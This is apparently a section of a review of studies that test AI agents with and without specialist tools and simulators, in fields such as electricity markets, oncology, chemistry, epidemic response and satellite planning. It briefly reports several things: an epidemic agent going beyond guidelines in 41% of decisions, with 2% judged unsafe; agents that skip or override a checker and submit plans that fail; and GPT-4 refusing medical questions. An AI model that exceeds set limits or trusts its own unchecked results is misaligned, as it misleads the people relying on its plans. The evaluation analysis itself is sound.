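Researchers have compared the same model with and without domain tools in fields from electricity markets to cancer treatment. One score nearly tripled with tools, some hardly changed and one fell by two-fifths. Most of the tasks involved finding facts, doing calculations or writing code rather than planning, though planners in these fields also have to do these things.

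### Facts the model lacks

In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 tasks like those that analysts of US electricity markets do. In one, the agent has to find how much a battery in west Texas could cost and still return 13% a year over 15 years. It needs the electricity prices from 2010 to 2024, which it can't get by reasoning alone. It then has to work out when the battery should have charged and discharged, which is a small scheduling problem. The tools included price databases, a search of regulatory documents, weather data and a program that optimises a battery's use.

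Seven models tried 30 of the harder tasks with the full set of tools and again without some of the specialist ones. All seven did better with the full set. Accuracy, roughly the share of expected facts and figures a model got right, rose from 0.25 to 0.48 for GPT-5.2, from 0.33 to 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.11 to 0.18 for GPT-5-mini, the weakest model.

With only 30 tasks, the uncertainty ranges are wide, and each model's range with tools overlaps its range without them. But all seven models did better with the tools, which would happen by luck only once in 128 times if the tools made no difference. The tools therefore almost certainly helped on these tasks. It is much less clear how much they would help on others, especially since the researchers picked some of their most challenging tasks for this test.

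Three language models, two of which were also among the seven being tested, graded the answers and scored each agent's approach from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's approach score fell only from 3.88 to 3.53 without the tools, so its approach was still reasonable and it mainly lacked the data to carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's approach score fell by a full point, so this was not true of every model.

Telling the agents which source to use made little difference. The researchers tested 61 tasks with and without the name of the right source in the question. Naming the source raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for four, and the only large change was DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 0.47 to 0.57. The agents used nearly the same mix of tools either way, though they searched the web more when the question named no source. They could apparently choose a suitable source themselves.

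The gain was much larger in a study of cancer treatment. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 the records of 20 fictional patients. GPT-4 also had about 6,800 medical documents and tools to outline a tumour on a scan, predict mutations from images of tissue, look up drugs for a mutation and search the web. For one patient, the agent used a program to outline the tumour on two scans, divided one area by the other and found that the tumour had grown almost fourfold.

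Clinicians had listed 109 treatments, tests and other items that good answers should include. The agent supplied 87.2% of them, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. However, GPT-4 alone couldn't examine the scans, so it often lacked information about whether a tumour was growing. The comparison therefore mostly shows that planning cancer treatment requires test results. A better control would have given GPT-4 the tools' readings as text, to separate the value of the information from the value of letting an agent gather it.

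These treatment plans are among the closest things to planning in this group of studies, but nobody carried them out. Clinicians judged six of the agent's 245 statements potentially harmful. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a later review, says the result shows "technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness", which seems right.

### Better sources

A tool can also replace poor information with better information. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on high-temperature superconductors, a field with thousands of papers and several competing theories. Experts wrote 67 questions. Four systems answered them using web search, and two others used 1,726 selected experimental papers. The experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

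*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) found that NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies, did best on balance, completeness and evidence. The other system with selected papers ranked second overall. The web-based systems tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the systems ran on different language models. The researchers had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, and the experts graded partly on balance. Several of the researchers work at Google, although blind grading makes that less of a concern. Running one model twice, once with web search and once with the selected papers, would have been a cleaner test.

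The failures are more informative. When asked for evidence of a quantum critical point, a type of phase transition at absolute zero, the systems missed relevant papers in the collection that didn't use that phrase. They also cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some of these materials without mentioning later papers in the collection that had revised it. An agent planning an experiment could make the same mistake and try to confirm a finding that later papers in its own database have revised.

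### Knowledge of how to use the software

Public health planners use simulations to compare policies such as vaccination campaigns. *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), a talk at the SciPy conference on scientific programming, described an exam in writing code for Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease. Automatic tests checked the code. The developers gave some agents connections to Starsim and a supporting code library, along with written guides to tasks such as building a simulation and fitting it to data.

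With this help, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 70% to 91%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78% with the tools, more than Opus scored without them. When the agents had only two minutes, the tools raised Opus's score from 13% to 65%. The guides added only 1–3% to the text the models processed, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains.

But the exam came from Starsim's online documentation, and the guides came from its tutorials and user guide, so the agents with tools were in effect taking an open-book exam. The result is useful to people who write Starsim code, since the documentation covers much of what they do. It is less useful for predicting performance on an unusual disease that the documentation doesn't cover. The exam also did not test the choice of vaccination policy, and an agent that writes a correct simulation may still choose a bad one.

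*ToolLibGen* (2025) gives some idea of how much this kind of overlap matters. The researchers had language models turn the solutions to many thousands of questions into a library of Python functions, then tested other models with the library. On mathematics questions used to build the library, GPT-4.1 improved from 49.3% to 59.3%. On mathematics questions from a different exam, it improved less than half as much, from 67.0% to 71.4%. If Starsim's gain shrank in proportion, it would be about nine points instead of 21, but this is a rough guess because the fields and questions are so different.

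In the same experiment, the content of the library mattered more than the ability to run code. Compared with plain reasoning, the three models' average scores on the new questions fell by 2.4 to 4.9 points when the models could only write and run their own Python, and rose by 3.5 to 6.5 points when they had the library.

Some of that content might work just as well if agents received it as text. *Rules to Tools* (2026) compared agents given rules for scientific computing as written instructions with agents given the same rules as programs they could run. On eight programming problems with two attempts each, the agents with text succeeded 13 times and those with programs 15 times. One problem accounted for the whole net difference. In another comparison, on tasks the developers had used while building the system, agents scored 3 out of 10 with text and 7 out of 10 with programs.

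These samples are tiny, but the design is good. A company considering a tool for its agents could first write the information the tool would provide into the prompt. Starsim's guides are text, so much of the 21-point gain may have come from documentation rather than software.

### Calculations the model does badly

Chemistry was one of the first fields in which researchers carefully compared agents with and without datasets and specialist software. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) equipped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 29 tools, including a chemical database and programs that predict reactions and the properties of molecules. They tested the agents on specialised tasks and on ordinary exam questions.

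| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a molecule's systematic name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
| Find the ingredients for a given product | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| School and college questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
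| College calculation questions | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

The first four rows are specialised tasks. The tools greatly improved scores for naming molecules, predicting products and predicting ingredients, tasks on which neither model scored above 22% alone. Both models were already much better at predicting side effects, where the tools added 26 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude. On the exam questions, five of the six scores fell with the tools. The exception was Claude on calculation questions, where a tool that runs code had an obvious use.

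With a chemist's help, the researchers classified the mistakes GPT-4o made when it had the tools. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% came from the tools themselves. On the school and college questions, more than 90% were mistakes in reasoning, often a small slip midway through an otherwise sensible solution. The researchers suspected that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the model from the question. The format a model has to use to call tools can also worsen its performance.

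If nearly all the mistakes on specialised tasks came from the tools, the agent did little more than pass on their answers. The two very different models also had almost identical scores. A chemist who already knows which program to run might therefore get the same results without the agent, but the researchers did not report scores for the tools alone.

Both models are long out of date, and current ones have far more chemical knowledge, but they still benefit from chemists' software. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 tasks from every stage of chemical research, first with tools and then with all tools disabled. Every model scored substantially lower without tools. The better models generally lost the most, presumably because they had used the software better.

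Even with tools, the best agent earned only slightly more than half of the available credit. Two of the hardest areas, planning how to make a molecule and choosing each new experiment based on earlier results, were also the most like domain planning. The software helps, but agents with it are still far from reliable at planning.

Medical calculators show more clearly why a specialist program can beat general ones. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment by Goodell and colleagues on calculations such as a patient's risk score. Ready-made calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based ones. They also worked better than either document search or a code interpreter alone. A likely reason is that a calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic,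 while document search leaves the arithmetic to the model and a code interpreter relies on the model to remember the formula.

### Tools the model does not need or cannot operate

Architects and builders store the details of a building in a digital file, but design programs organise these files in different ways. The width of a door might appear as "Width", "Rough Width", "NominalWidth" or, in a German file, "Breite". In *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 514 questions about such files. All the agents in the main comparison could write code, run it on the file, look at the result and try again. Some also had documentation, functions written by experts or functions written by other language-model agents.

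| Help provided | GLM 4.7 | GLM 4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Documentation | 56.6% | 30.6% |
| Functions written by experts | 55.4% | 15.4% |
| Functions written by agents | 55.4% | 23.8% |

None of the extra help made a noticeable difference to GLM 4.7, the stronger model. It could already open a file and check how that building's doors were stored, whereas a ready-made function relies on an assumption made in advance. The group's earlier system relied entirely on 29 such functions, and faulty or missing functions caused 45% of its errors.

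The agents "without" help could still run code repeatedly, which is a very powerful tool. GLM 4.7 scored 19.1% when it could run only one piece of code before answering. Being able to look at a result and try again therefore raised its score by 37 points, far more than the experts' functions could have added.

GLM 4.5 Air did much worse with the experts' functions, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 20.2% to 50.6%. It kept calling the functions without making progress until it ran out of steps. The instructions told agents to prefer these functions to their own code, which probably made this worse.

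When GLM 4.5 Air gave an answer, it was right about as often with the functions (31%) as without them (32%). But it answered fewer questions with the functions, so its wrong answers fell from about 54% of all questions to 34%. Someone who would be badly misled by a wrong measurement might prefer the agent with the functions, even though it left questions unanswered because it ran out of steps rather than because it recognised the limits of its knowledge.

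Weaker models had similar trouble in the cancer study. GPT-4 made 56 of the 64 required tool calls (87.5%) successfully. Llama-3 70B, an open model of the time, completed 39% of them and Mixtral 8x7B completed 8%. Llama also invented tumour locations and ran calculations on meaningless numbers. Newer open models are much better at calling tools, but a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers should still test the model's tool calling first.

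Web search can also make a specialist tool unnecessary. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 621 questions that require an agent to combine several facts about medicine, finance, places, videos or other subjects. GPT-5 answered 38.2% correctly with web search and 38.6% with the specialist tools. GLM-4.5 answered 20.6% correctly with web search and 21.5% with the specialist tools.

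These gains are surprisingly small, given that the researchers built the questions from the specialist tools' own output and rewrote them until web search alone failed to answer them. The averages also combine large gains and losses. The tools raised GPT-5's score by 7 points on maps and 10 on videos, where web pages rarely contain the necessary details, but lowered it by about 10 points in both medicine and finance.

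This is partly because, on questions about a single subject, the specialist tools replaced web search instead of adding to it. GPT-5 was already good at finding medical facts on the web, scoring 53%, so removing web search could lower its score a lot. GLM-4.5 scored only 28% on medicine with web search and gained 7 points from the same specialist tools. The finance questions also had 29 tools, and agents chose the wrong tool more often when they had more to choose from. Giving GPT-5 both web search and one subject's tools would have been a more useful test for most developers, who have no reason to remove web search.

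### The results together

The table omits the superconductivity test because it did not use the same model in both conditions. "Without" refers to the control agents, whose resources varied widely.

| Study | Work tested | Model | Tasks | Without | With | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferber and colleagues | Proposing cancer treatment | GPT-4 | 20 patients | 30.3% | 87.2% | Control could not examine the scans |
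| Yu and colleagues | Predicting reaction products | GPT-4o | 50 | 12% | 78% | No scores for the tools alone |
| Yu and colleagues | School and college chemistry | GPT-4o | 70 | 80.5% | 71.0% | Exam questions, far from planning |
| *Crucible* | Chemical research, including some planning | 14 models | 1,078 | Lower for all 14 | Just over half for the best | Control had no tools of any kind |
| Akinpelu and colleagues | Analysis of electricity markets, including some scheduling | GPT-5.2 | 30 | 25% | 48% | Few tasks, graded by language models |
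| SciPy | Coding disease simulations | Claude Opus 4.6 | One exam | 70% | 91% | Exam and guides shared a source |
| *ToolLibGen* | Mathematics | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 49.3% | 59.3% | Library came from the same questions |
| Du and colleagues | Finding and combining facts | GPT-5 | 621 | 38.2% | 38.6% | Tools mostly replaced web search |
| Hellin and colleagues | Finding facts about buildings | GLM 4.7 | 514 | 56.0% | 55.4% | Only two models, from one company |
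| Hellin and colleagues | Finding facts about buildings | GLM 4.5 Air | 514 | 25.7% | 15.4% | Prompt favoured the ready-made functions |

The largest gains came where the model could do little without the tool and had no substitute for it. GPT-4 had no other way to process a scan, and GPT-4o had no other way to predict a reaction. The gains almost vanished where the control agents could search the web or run code without limit. A tool's benefit therefore depends on what else the agent can use, so a study that compares a specialist tool with no tools will usually overstate its benefit to a modern agent.

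Specialist tools sometimes work better than general ones. The medical calculators beat a code interpreter, and GPT-4.1 did better with a library of functions than with Python alone. In both cases, the specialist tool contained a method that the model might not have recalled. Hellin and colleagues suspect that GLM 4.7 did not need documentation because the code library for reading building files is mature and common in training data. A specialist tool is more likely to help with a private or fast-changing program, because training data on it will be missing or out of date.

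For a satellite operator, this suggests that live readings of battery charge would help any agent, because no model can work them out. A library of standard orbit calculations would probably add less to a strong model that can write its own. The library might still be worth having, because in the run that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent's own orbit calculation was slightly wrong, and the agent discovered the error only because a separate program checked the result.

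### Few tests of consistency

Hardly any of these studies measured whether an agent succeeds every time. Ferber and colleagues ran each case once, but when GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, they started again until it answered. Yu and colleagues ran the exam questions three times but published only the averages. The uncertainty ranges in the building study show how the score might vary with different questions, but not how it might vary if the agent answered the same questions again.

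Akinpelu and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to zero to make the results reproducible. This does not remove the differences between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with coding agents. The energy study reports how often agents failed to return a useful answer, for example because they ran out of steps. This happened in 0.8% of the 243 tasks with GPT-5.2 and 20.2% with DeepSeek V3.2, even though both had the same tools.

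The best evidence on changed conditions comes from the cancer study. Ferber and colleagues made 15 versions of each case by varying the patient's age, sex and origin, and checked whether the agent still used its tools properly. Those details mattered less than the number of tools a case required. This is to be expected if errors compound, since an agent that makes each necessary call 87.5% of the time, as GPT-4 did, would make all five calls in a five-call case only about half the time.

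## Removing the simulator: what ablation studies show

Researchers have removed or replaced the simulator in agents for drug manufacturing, engineering models and simulated driving. Related studies of epidemics and space missions kept the simulator or checker and compared agents that used it in different ways. Some of the differences are very large, but their significance depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and what they used to score the results.

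### Advice on growing crystals

Drug makers often purify an ingredient by crystallising it from a solution, and the size of the crystals depends on conditions such as how fast the solution cools. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that advises engineers on these conditions, built by researchers at the University of Stuttgart and the drug company AstraZeneca.

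The assistant uses GPT-4o in separate roles to work out what the engineer wants, decide which simulations would help, and write the code to run them. It changes one setting at a time, compares the result with that of the engineer's current set-up, and recommends a change. The simulator is a proprietary industrial model that combines physical equations with fitted parameters.

Two senior specialists rated four versions of the system on five tasks, using a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also counted expressions of uncertainty.

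| Version | Correctness | Helpfulness | Uncertain expressions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.1 | 4.2 | 13.7 |
| No analysis of the engineer's request | 3.4 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| No simulator | Below 3 | Below 3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | Below 3 | Below 3 | 57.1 |

The simulator changed the answers. Without it, the other roles produced answers hardly more definite than those of GPT-4o alone. Its results also contradicted about a quarter of the full system's hypotheses. However, the agent made only 64% of the simulation calls that the specialists considered necessary.

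But the ratings are weak evidence that the advice was right. The specialists judged correctness by how well an answer matched their own experience, and they could see whether its reasoning included simulations. They gave scores below 3 because the answers were too vague to use, not because they found them wrong.

The count of uncertain expressions is even harder to interpret. It treats words such as "may" and "if", and ranges such as "5 to 10 °C", as faults. Running a simulation may justify more definite answers. But a reliable agent should also express uncertainty when it lacks evidence, and this measure would give a better score to an agent that was confident and wrong.

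In one of the researchers' own examples, the simulator led the system to contradict usual practice. An engineer wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres from a solution cooling at 5.25°C an hour. GPT-4o alone suggested slower cooling, such as 3°C an hour, which is the usual way to get larger crystals. The full system compared the two rates in the simulator, found that the faster one gave larger crystals, and told the engineer to "consider further increasing the cooling rate beyond 5.25".

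Only GPT-4o's answer names a new cooling rate, although Xia and colleagues present its advice as vague and the full system's as precise. The full system's answer also mentions no simulation above 5.25°C an hour, so the agent seems to have been extrapolating.

The researchers did not try either rate in a real crystalliser, so the study does not show whether the simulator is right about this substance. The simulator may have saved the engineer from a mistake that textbook knowledge would have caused, or it may have turned good advice into bad.

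### Engineering models without test runs

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. It tests agents on Simulink, a program in which engineers build models from connected blocks and simulate them. An agent receives a written specification, for example of an electric axle that recovers energy when braking, and has to build a model that behaves correctly in test scenarios it has not seen. An agent that has to write its own simulator before it can plan needs much the same skill, though the task itself is not planning.

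The researchers ran each agent three times on 101 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, 42.86 out of 100. The researchers then picked ten tasks on which it had done well, one from each field of engineering, and reran it on those with fewer tools.

| Tools | Delivered a model | Model ran | Passed basic engineering checks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78.46 |
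| No simulation runs | 53% | 33% | 13% | 7.88 |
| Scripts only | 60% | 50% | 40% | 18.23 |

In the second set-up, the agent could still build, inspect and compile a model but not run it. In the third, it lost its whole interface to Simulink but could still send scripts to the underlying software, presumably including ones that run simulations.

A fall from 78 to 8 is too large for chance to explain, but the choice of tasks inflates it, because tasks with high scores have the most room to fall. The agent was also lucky on some of these tasks, and the researchers reused those scores for the full set-up instead of running it again. Because scores cannot go below zero, removing simulation could have lowered Opus 4.8's average across all 101 tasks by at most 42.86 points, compared with 71 on the ten it was good at.

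The scoring also exaggerates small failures, because a model that fails the basic engineering checks gets zero however close it came to passing. Without simulation, eight of the ten tasks averaged exactly zero, while a communication task still scored 61.

Without simulation, the agent delivered no model in nearly half of the runs, even though saving a file does not require a simulation. The server rejected every attempt to simulate, which may have disrupted the agent's work as well as depriving it of feedback. If so, the result overstates the value of the feedback itself.

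The results with scripts alone suggest that how an agent accesses its simulator matters nearly as much as having one. Opus 4.8 lost 60 points with this clumsier access. The loss was very uneven across tasks. The agent did slightly better than before on a battery task and a fluid task but scored zero on seven others.

Unlike most studies of tools, this one has some evidence on consistency. With all its tools, Opus 4.8 passed the basic checks in all 30 runs of the ten tasks, compared with four of 30 without simulation. The perfect result partly reflects the choice of tasks, since across all 101 tasks it passed 77% of the time. On 92% of those tasks, its three runs either all passed or all failed, so rerunning a failed task would seldom have helped.

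### Epidemic measures in a learned world model

Epidemic response is planning in a fuller sense, because the measures chosen in one week change the situation in the next. In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose measures such as mask rules, testing and school closures for US states. A world model trained on data from earlier weeks predicted the resulting cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

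The language model also had public-health guidelines and standard formulas, such as one for estimating how fast a disease is spreading. After each batch of simulated epidemics, a separate program analysed what had gone wrong and wrote lessons for the language model to look up later.

The researchers tested the system on real US Covid data and on artificial Covid and flu data from conventional epidemic simulators. On the real data, the world model learned from data covering December 2020 to September 2021, and the agent planned for the Omicron wave of early 2022. The table shows the reduction in hospitalisations over eight weeks compared with a reference policy based on past measures. EpidRLearn, the best of the older methods, learns by trial and error.

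| Planner | Real data, scored in the world model | Artificial Covid data, scored in the world model | Artificial Covid data, scored in the original simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpidRLearn | 37.5% | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| Language model | 46.0% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| With formulas and guidelines as fixed skills | 48.0% | 17.8% | 19.6% |
| With skills and lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 25.5% |

The 59.3% is a prediction from the same world model that the agent used for planning. The wave it concerns happened only once, under the measures states actually took. The score counts only hospitalisations and leaves out the cost of the measures, so a planner could improve it by choosing stricter measures.

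Memon and colleagues recognised that a planner might do well by exploiting the world model's mistakes, so they reran the policies for the artificial Covid data in the simulator that had generated the data. All six methods kept the same order, and the language model's reductions grew slightly. If the agent had mainly been exploiting the world model's errors, the optimizer's curse would have made its reductions shrink, so this is good evidence that it wasn't doing so on the artificial data.

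But the world model had learned from that simulator, so it shares the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator is wrong about how people respond to a stay-at-home order, the world model will have learned the same mistake, and the check cannot reveal it. The check is impossible on the real data, because no simulator generated the Omicron wave. The world model is also most likely to be wrong on those data, since Omicron spread faster and caused milder illness than the variants the model had learned from.

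In Ohio, the predicted benefit of the agent's measures was only slightly larger than the world model's average error. During the Delta wave, the model's predictions were off by an average of 1.56 hospitalisations per 100,000 people, and the agent's measures lowered the predicted peak by 1.68. Some errors would affect the predictions with and without the measures equally and cancel out when the two are compared, but nobody can tell how many.

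The researchers trained five copies of the world model and found that predictions tended to be least accurate where the copies disagreed. An agent could use this disagreement to decide when to ask for help. However, the predictions were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only about 68%.

### What the lessons and the language model add

The epidemic study has several ablations, but none removes the whole world model, so the study cannot show how well the same language model would plan without one. The closest ablation removes the lessons, which come from simulated epidemics. On the real data, this lowers the predicted reduction from 59.3% to 48.0%.

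Some of that gain may be specific to the world model. When the researchers used lessons from the Omicron data with the world model for the artificial data, hospitalisations rose by 12.1% overall and by 29.5% in Nevada. The researchers suggest that the lessons made the agent respond too weakly, because stricter measures achieve little against Omicron but a lot in a first wave.

An appendix adds another explanation. The world model for the real data predicted too many Omicron hospitalisations, and an important lesson corrected for this. The other world model predicted too few, so the same lesson made its errors worse. If so, the agent had partly learned the faults of one simulator, and some of the 11-point gain on the real data could come from a corrected forecast rather than from fewer patients.

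Notes from earlier attempts can make results worse in space planning too. Wang and colleagues gave an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro notes from its practice cases. On tasks that involved adding relay satellites, the average share of communication requests it served rose from 56% to 83%. But the notes could mislead the agent when a new case needed a different arrangement. In one relay case, it served 92% of requests without notes and 19% with them.

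The best evidence of the language model's own contribution is a comparison with a fixed rule. The rule used estimates of the disease's spread and severity to determine how strict measures should be, using the same formulas and limits as the agent. In the simulator that generated the artificial data, the rule reduced hospitalisations by 21.4%, the language model by 36.5%, and the language model with lessons by 39.3%. These figures are comparable only with each other because the table's figures come from a different set of simulated epidemics.

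The average strictness was almost the same for all three, so the language model did better by choosing when and where to act. This result is more convincing than the 59.3%, because it controls for strictness and does not rely on the planning model for its score. Still, the rule was simple, and a better one might close some of the gap.

A stronger language model did not necessarily plan better. The researchers tried six models on the artificial Covid data, and plans from the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, led to the fewest hospitalisations, about half as many as GPT-5's. The score may therefore not measure planning skill well. One possible explanation for the result is that the smaller model proposed stricter measures.

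The agent also went beyond what the guidelines allowed in 41% of its 2,640 decisions on the real data. Nearly all of these decisions kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining, but the researchers classed 2% of all decisions as unsafe and referred them for human approval.

### Agents that could ignore the checker

Each agent in *AstroAgentBench* had to write its own planning code within two hours, including the calculations of orbits and camera angles, and could call a physics-based checker any number of times. Wang and colleagues tested five agent systems on seven kinds of task, with five cases of each. They compared the agents' scores with those of specialised solvers and published solutions.

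| Task | Best agent | Best solver reference |
|---|---|---|
| Assign ground antennas to spacecraft | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Design satellites that revisit the same targets | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Add relay satellites to a network | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Choose which photographs a satellite takes | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Schedule photographs for a group of satellites | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Photograph whole regions | 73.2 | 86.4 |
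| Photograph targets from two angles for 3D images | 68.9 | 96.1 |

The best agents beat the references on four kinds of task, came close on a fifth and were clearly behind on the last two. This is impressive for agents that had to write their own planners, but most of the leads are small. With only five cases per task, the best agent's average on relay satellites could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 78. The best agent varied by task, with GPT-5.4 leading on antennas and relays and Claude Opus 4.6 on revisiting targets.

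Each agent in effect had two simulators, its own and the one inside the checker, and its success depended heavily on what it did when their results differed. The successful agents corrected their own code, as the one in the camera-angle example did. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weaker models, sometimes kept using its own simulator's results after the checker had contradicted them.

Other agents never consulted the checker. The number of calls varied widely, even for one agent:

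| Agent and task | Checker calls per case | Cases with no call | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, revisiting targets | 13.6 | 0 of 5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, relay satellites | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole regions | 0 | 5 of 5 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4, 3D images | 8.8 | 0 of 5 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3D images | 47.2 | 0 of 5 | 13.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7, relay satellites | 19.4 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

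Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the task of revisiting targets, where it used the checker in every case. On the whole-region task, it never called the checker and photographed nothing in any of the five cases. In one of these runs, the agent had read the case files but not the full instructions, and it invented a name for the camera-angle field. Its own test program approved a schedule of 64 photographs, but the official scoring program recognised none of them. The agent's 21 points were for unused battery power and for taking few photographs.

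A single call to the checker would probably have exposed that mistake. But the agents chose whether to call it, so the runs without calls may have differed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.7 each began writing an answer before reading the full instructions in roughly half of their runs. Blocking the checker at random would separate the effect of not using it from the effect of starting to write too early.

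Calling the checker often did not guarantee a useful plan either. MiniMax M2.7 called it 19 times per relay case but still submitted plans that served no communication requests, because it stopped once the checker accepted a plan as valid. Across all 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero.

Misreading the checker's rules can also ruin a nearly correct plan. To make a 3D image, a satellite has to photograph the same place from two angles. The instructions were ambiguous about whether a positive sideways angle meant left or right, and Kimi K2.6 used the wrong convention. The checker accepted its photographs as valid, but they did not overlap, and the model's average score was 0.25. When the researchers reversed the signs in two of its schedules, the share of targets covered rose from 1.7% to 89% in one and from 0.7% to 97% in the other.

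Kimi K2.6 could have noticed this from the checker's repeated reports of no overlap. Wang and colleagues tested whether written advice would help agents use such feedback. Their guides included an instruction to treat the agents' own code as a source of candidates, not as proof. With the full guide, DeepSeek V4 Pro's coverage of whole regions rose from 40% to 64%. The guide also contained much other advice about searching for plans, so the gain may not have come from this instruction.

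### Scoring a plan with the simulator that produced it

An ablation compares a system built around a simulator with the same system after the simulator is removed. The drop in performance usually overstates what the simulator adds, because someone without a simulator would build a different system. The crystallisation assistant, for example, has roles for planning, running and interpreting simulations, which serve little purpose when no simulations are available.

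*REINS* (2026), a study of simulated driving, has a better control. It replaces the learned world model with a crude one that assumes other vehicles keep moving at the same speed, rather than removing the model entirely. With the crude model, collision rates rose by 49% on a highway and 48% at an intersection. This comparison measures how much a good simulator adds over a crude one, and developers often have to choose between the two.

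The other common weakness is in the scoring.

| Study | What the agent used | What scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Crystallisation simulator | Two specialists who could see the simulation results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulink | Simulink, with hidden test scenarios |
| Memon and colleagues, real data | Learned world model | The same world model |
| Memon and colleagues, artificial Covid data | Learned world model | The same world model and the simulator that generated its training data |
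| Wang and colleagues | Its own code and a checker | The same checker |
| *REINS* | Learned world model | Simulated traffic |

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Running a model in Simulink is the right way to test whether it works there, and hidden scenarios stop an agent from fitting its model to the tests. A shared checker is also fair for comparing agents with solvers, since both must satisfy the same rules. Its results are less informative for a satellite operator, because an agent that corrects its code to match the checker also copies the checker's simplifications. In the revisiting task, the checker's orbit model accounts for gravity and the Earth's bulge but omits air resistance. That omission probably matters little over two days but could matter over months.

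Claims about hospital patients need more independent scoring, such as in a second simulator that another team built. Using that simulator to compare plans the agent made with its world model and plans it made without it would show whether the agent had merely learned to score well in its own model. Simulator errors can add up over time, so good results over eight weeks are weak evidence that a policy will work for a year.

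For the crystallisation assistant, a small real experiment would be more useful than another simulator. GPT-4o alone and the full system gave different answers on whether faster cooling makes the crystals larger. An engineer could cool one batch at 3°C an hour and another at 5.25°C, repeat each a few times and measure the crystals.

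## Laboratory experiments and systems in operation

A physical experiment can reveal a fact that nobody wrote into a simulator or a plan checker. Some laboratories now let language models choose which experiments to run, and NASA has driven a rover on Mars along routes that a model planned. These cases show that an agent can do the work and how it can go wrong, but rarely how often it would fail or whether a simpler method would have done as well.

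### The closed loop

In a closed-loop laboratory, a program proposes an experiment, automated equipment runs it, an instrument measures the result, and the program uses that result to choose the next experiment. The cycle repeats until the program reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

The program that chooses the next experiment doesn't have to be a language model. Chemists often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next experiment based on both how good the result is likely to be and how uncertain that prediction is. Because it does the same job as a language-model agent, it is the natural alternative to one.

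*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a robot that mixes food colouring. To match a target mixture, the robot put red, yellow and blue dye and water into a small well, and a reader measured how much light the result absorbed at three wavelengths. Claude Opus 5 could write and run code between experiments. Its instructions called the volumes x and the measurements y, so it could not use its knowledge of colour.

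| Target | Mixtures needed by Claude Opus 5 | Mixtures needed by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

Opus 5 did better on all three targets, but the researchers ran each method only once per target. The Bayesian program also had to start with 12 random mixtures, while Opus 5 started with equal amounts of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. On two of the targets, Opus 5 finished before the Bayesian program would have chosen its first non-random mixture. A fairer test would give both methods the same start and include a simple program that fits a formula to the measurements, since that is much of what Opus 5 did.

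### Coscientist and ChemCrow

The first two well-known chemistry agents both used GPT-4. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, Coscientist, which carried out two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules. It looked up suitable conditions on the web, chose from the chemicals provided, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The program used a wrong command for the heater, so Coscientist consulted the robot's documentation and corrected it. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

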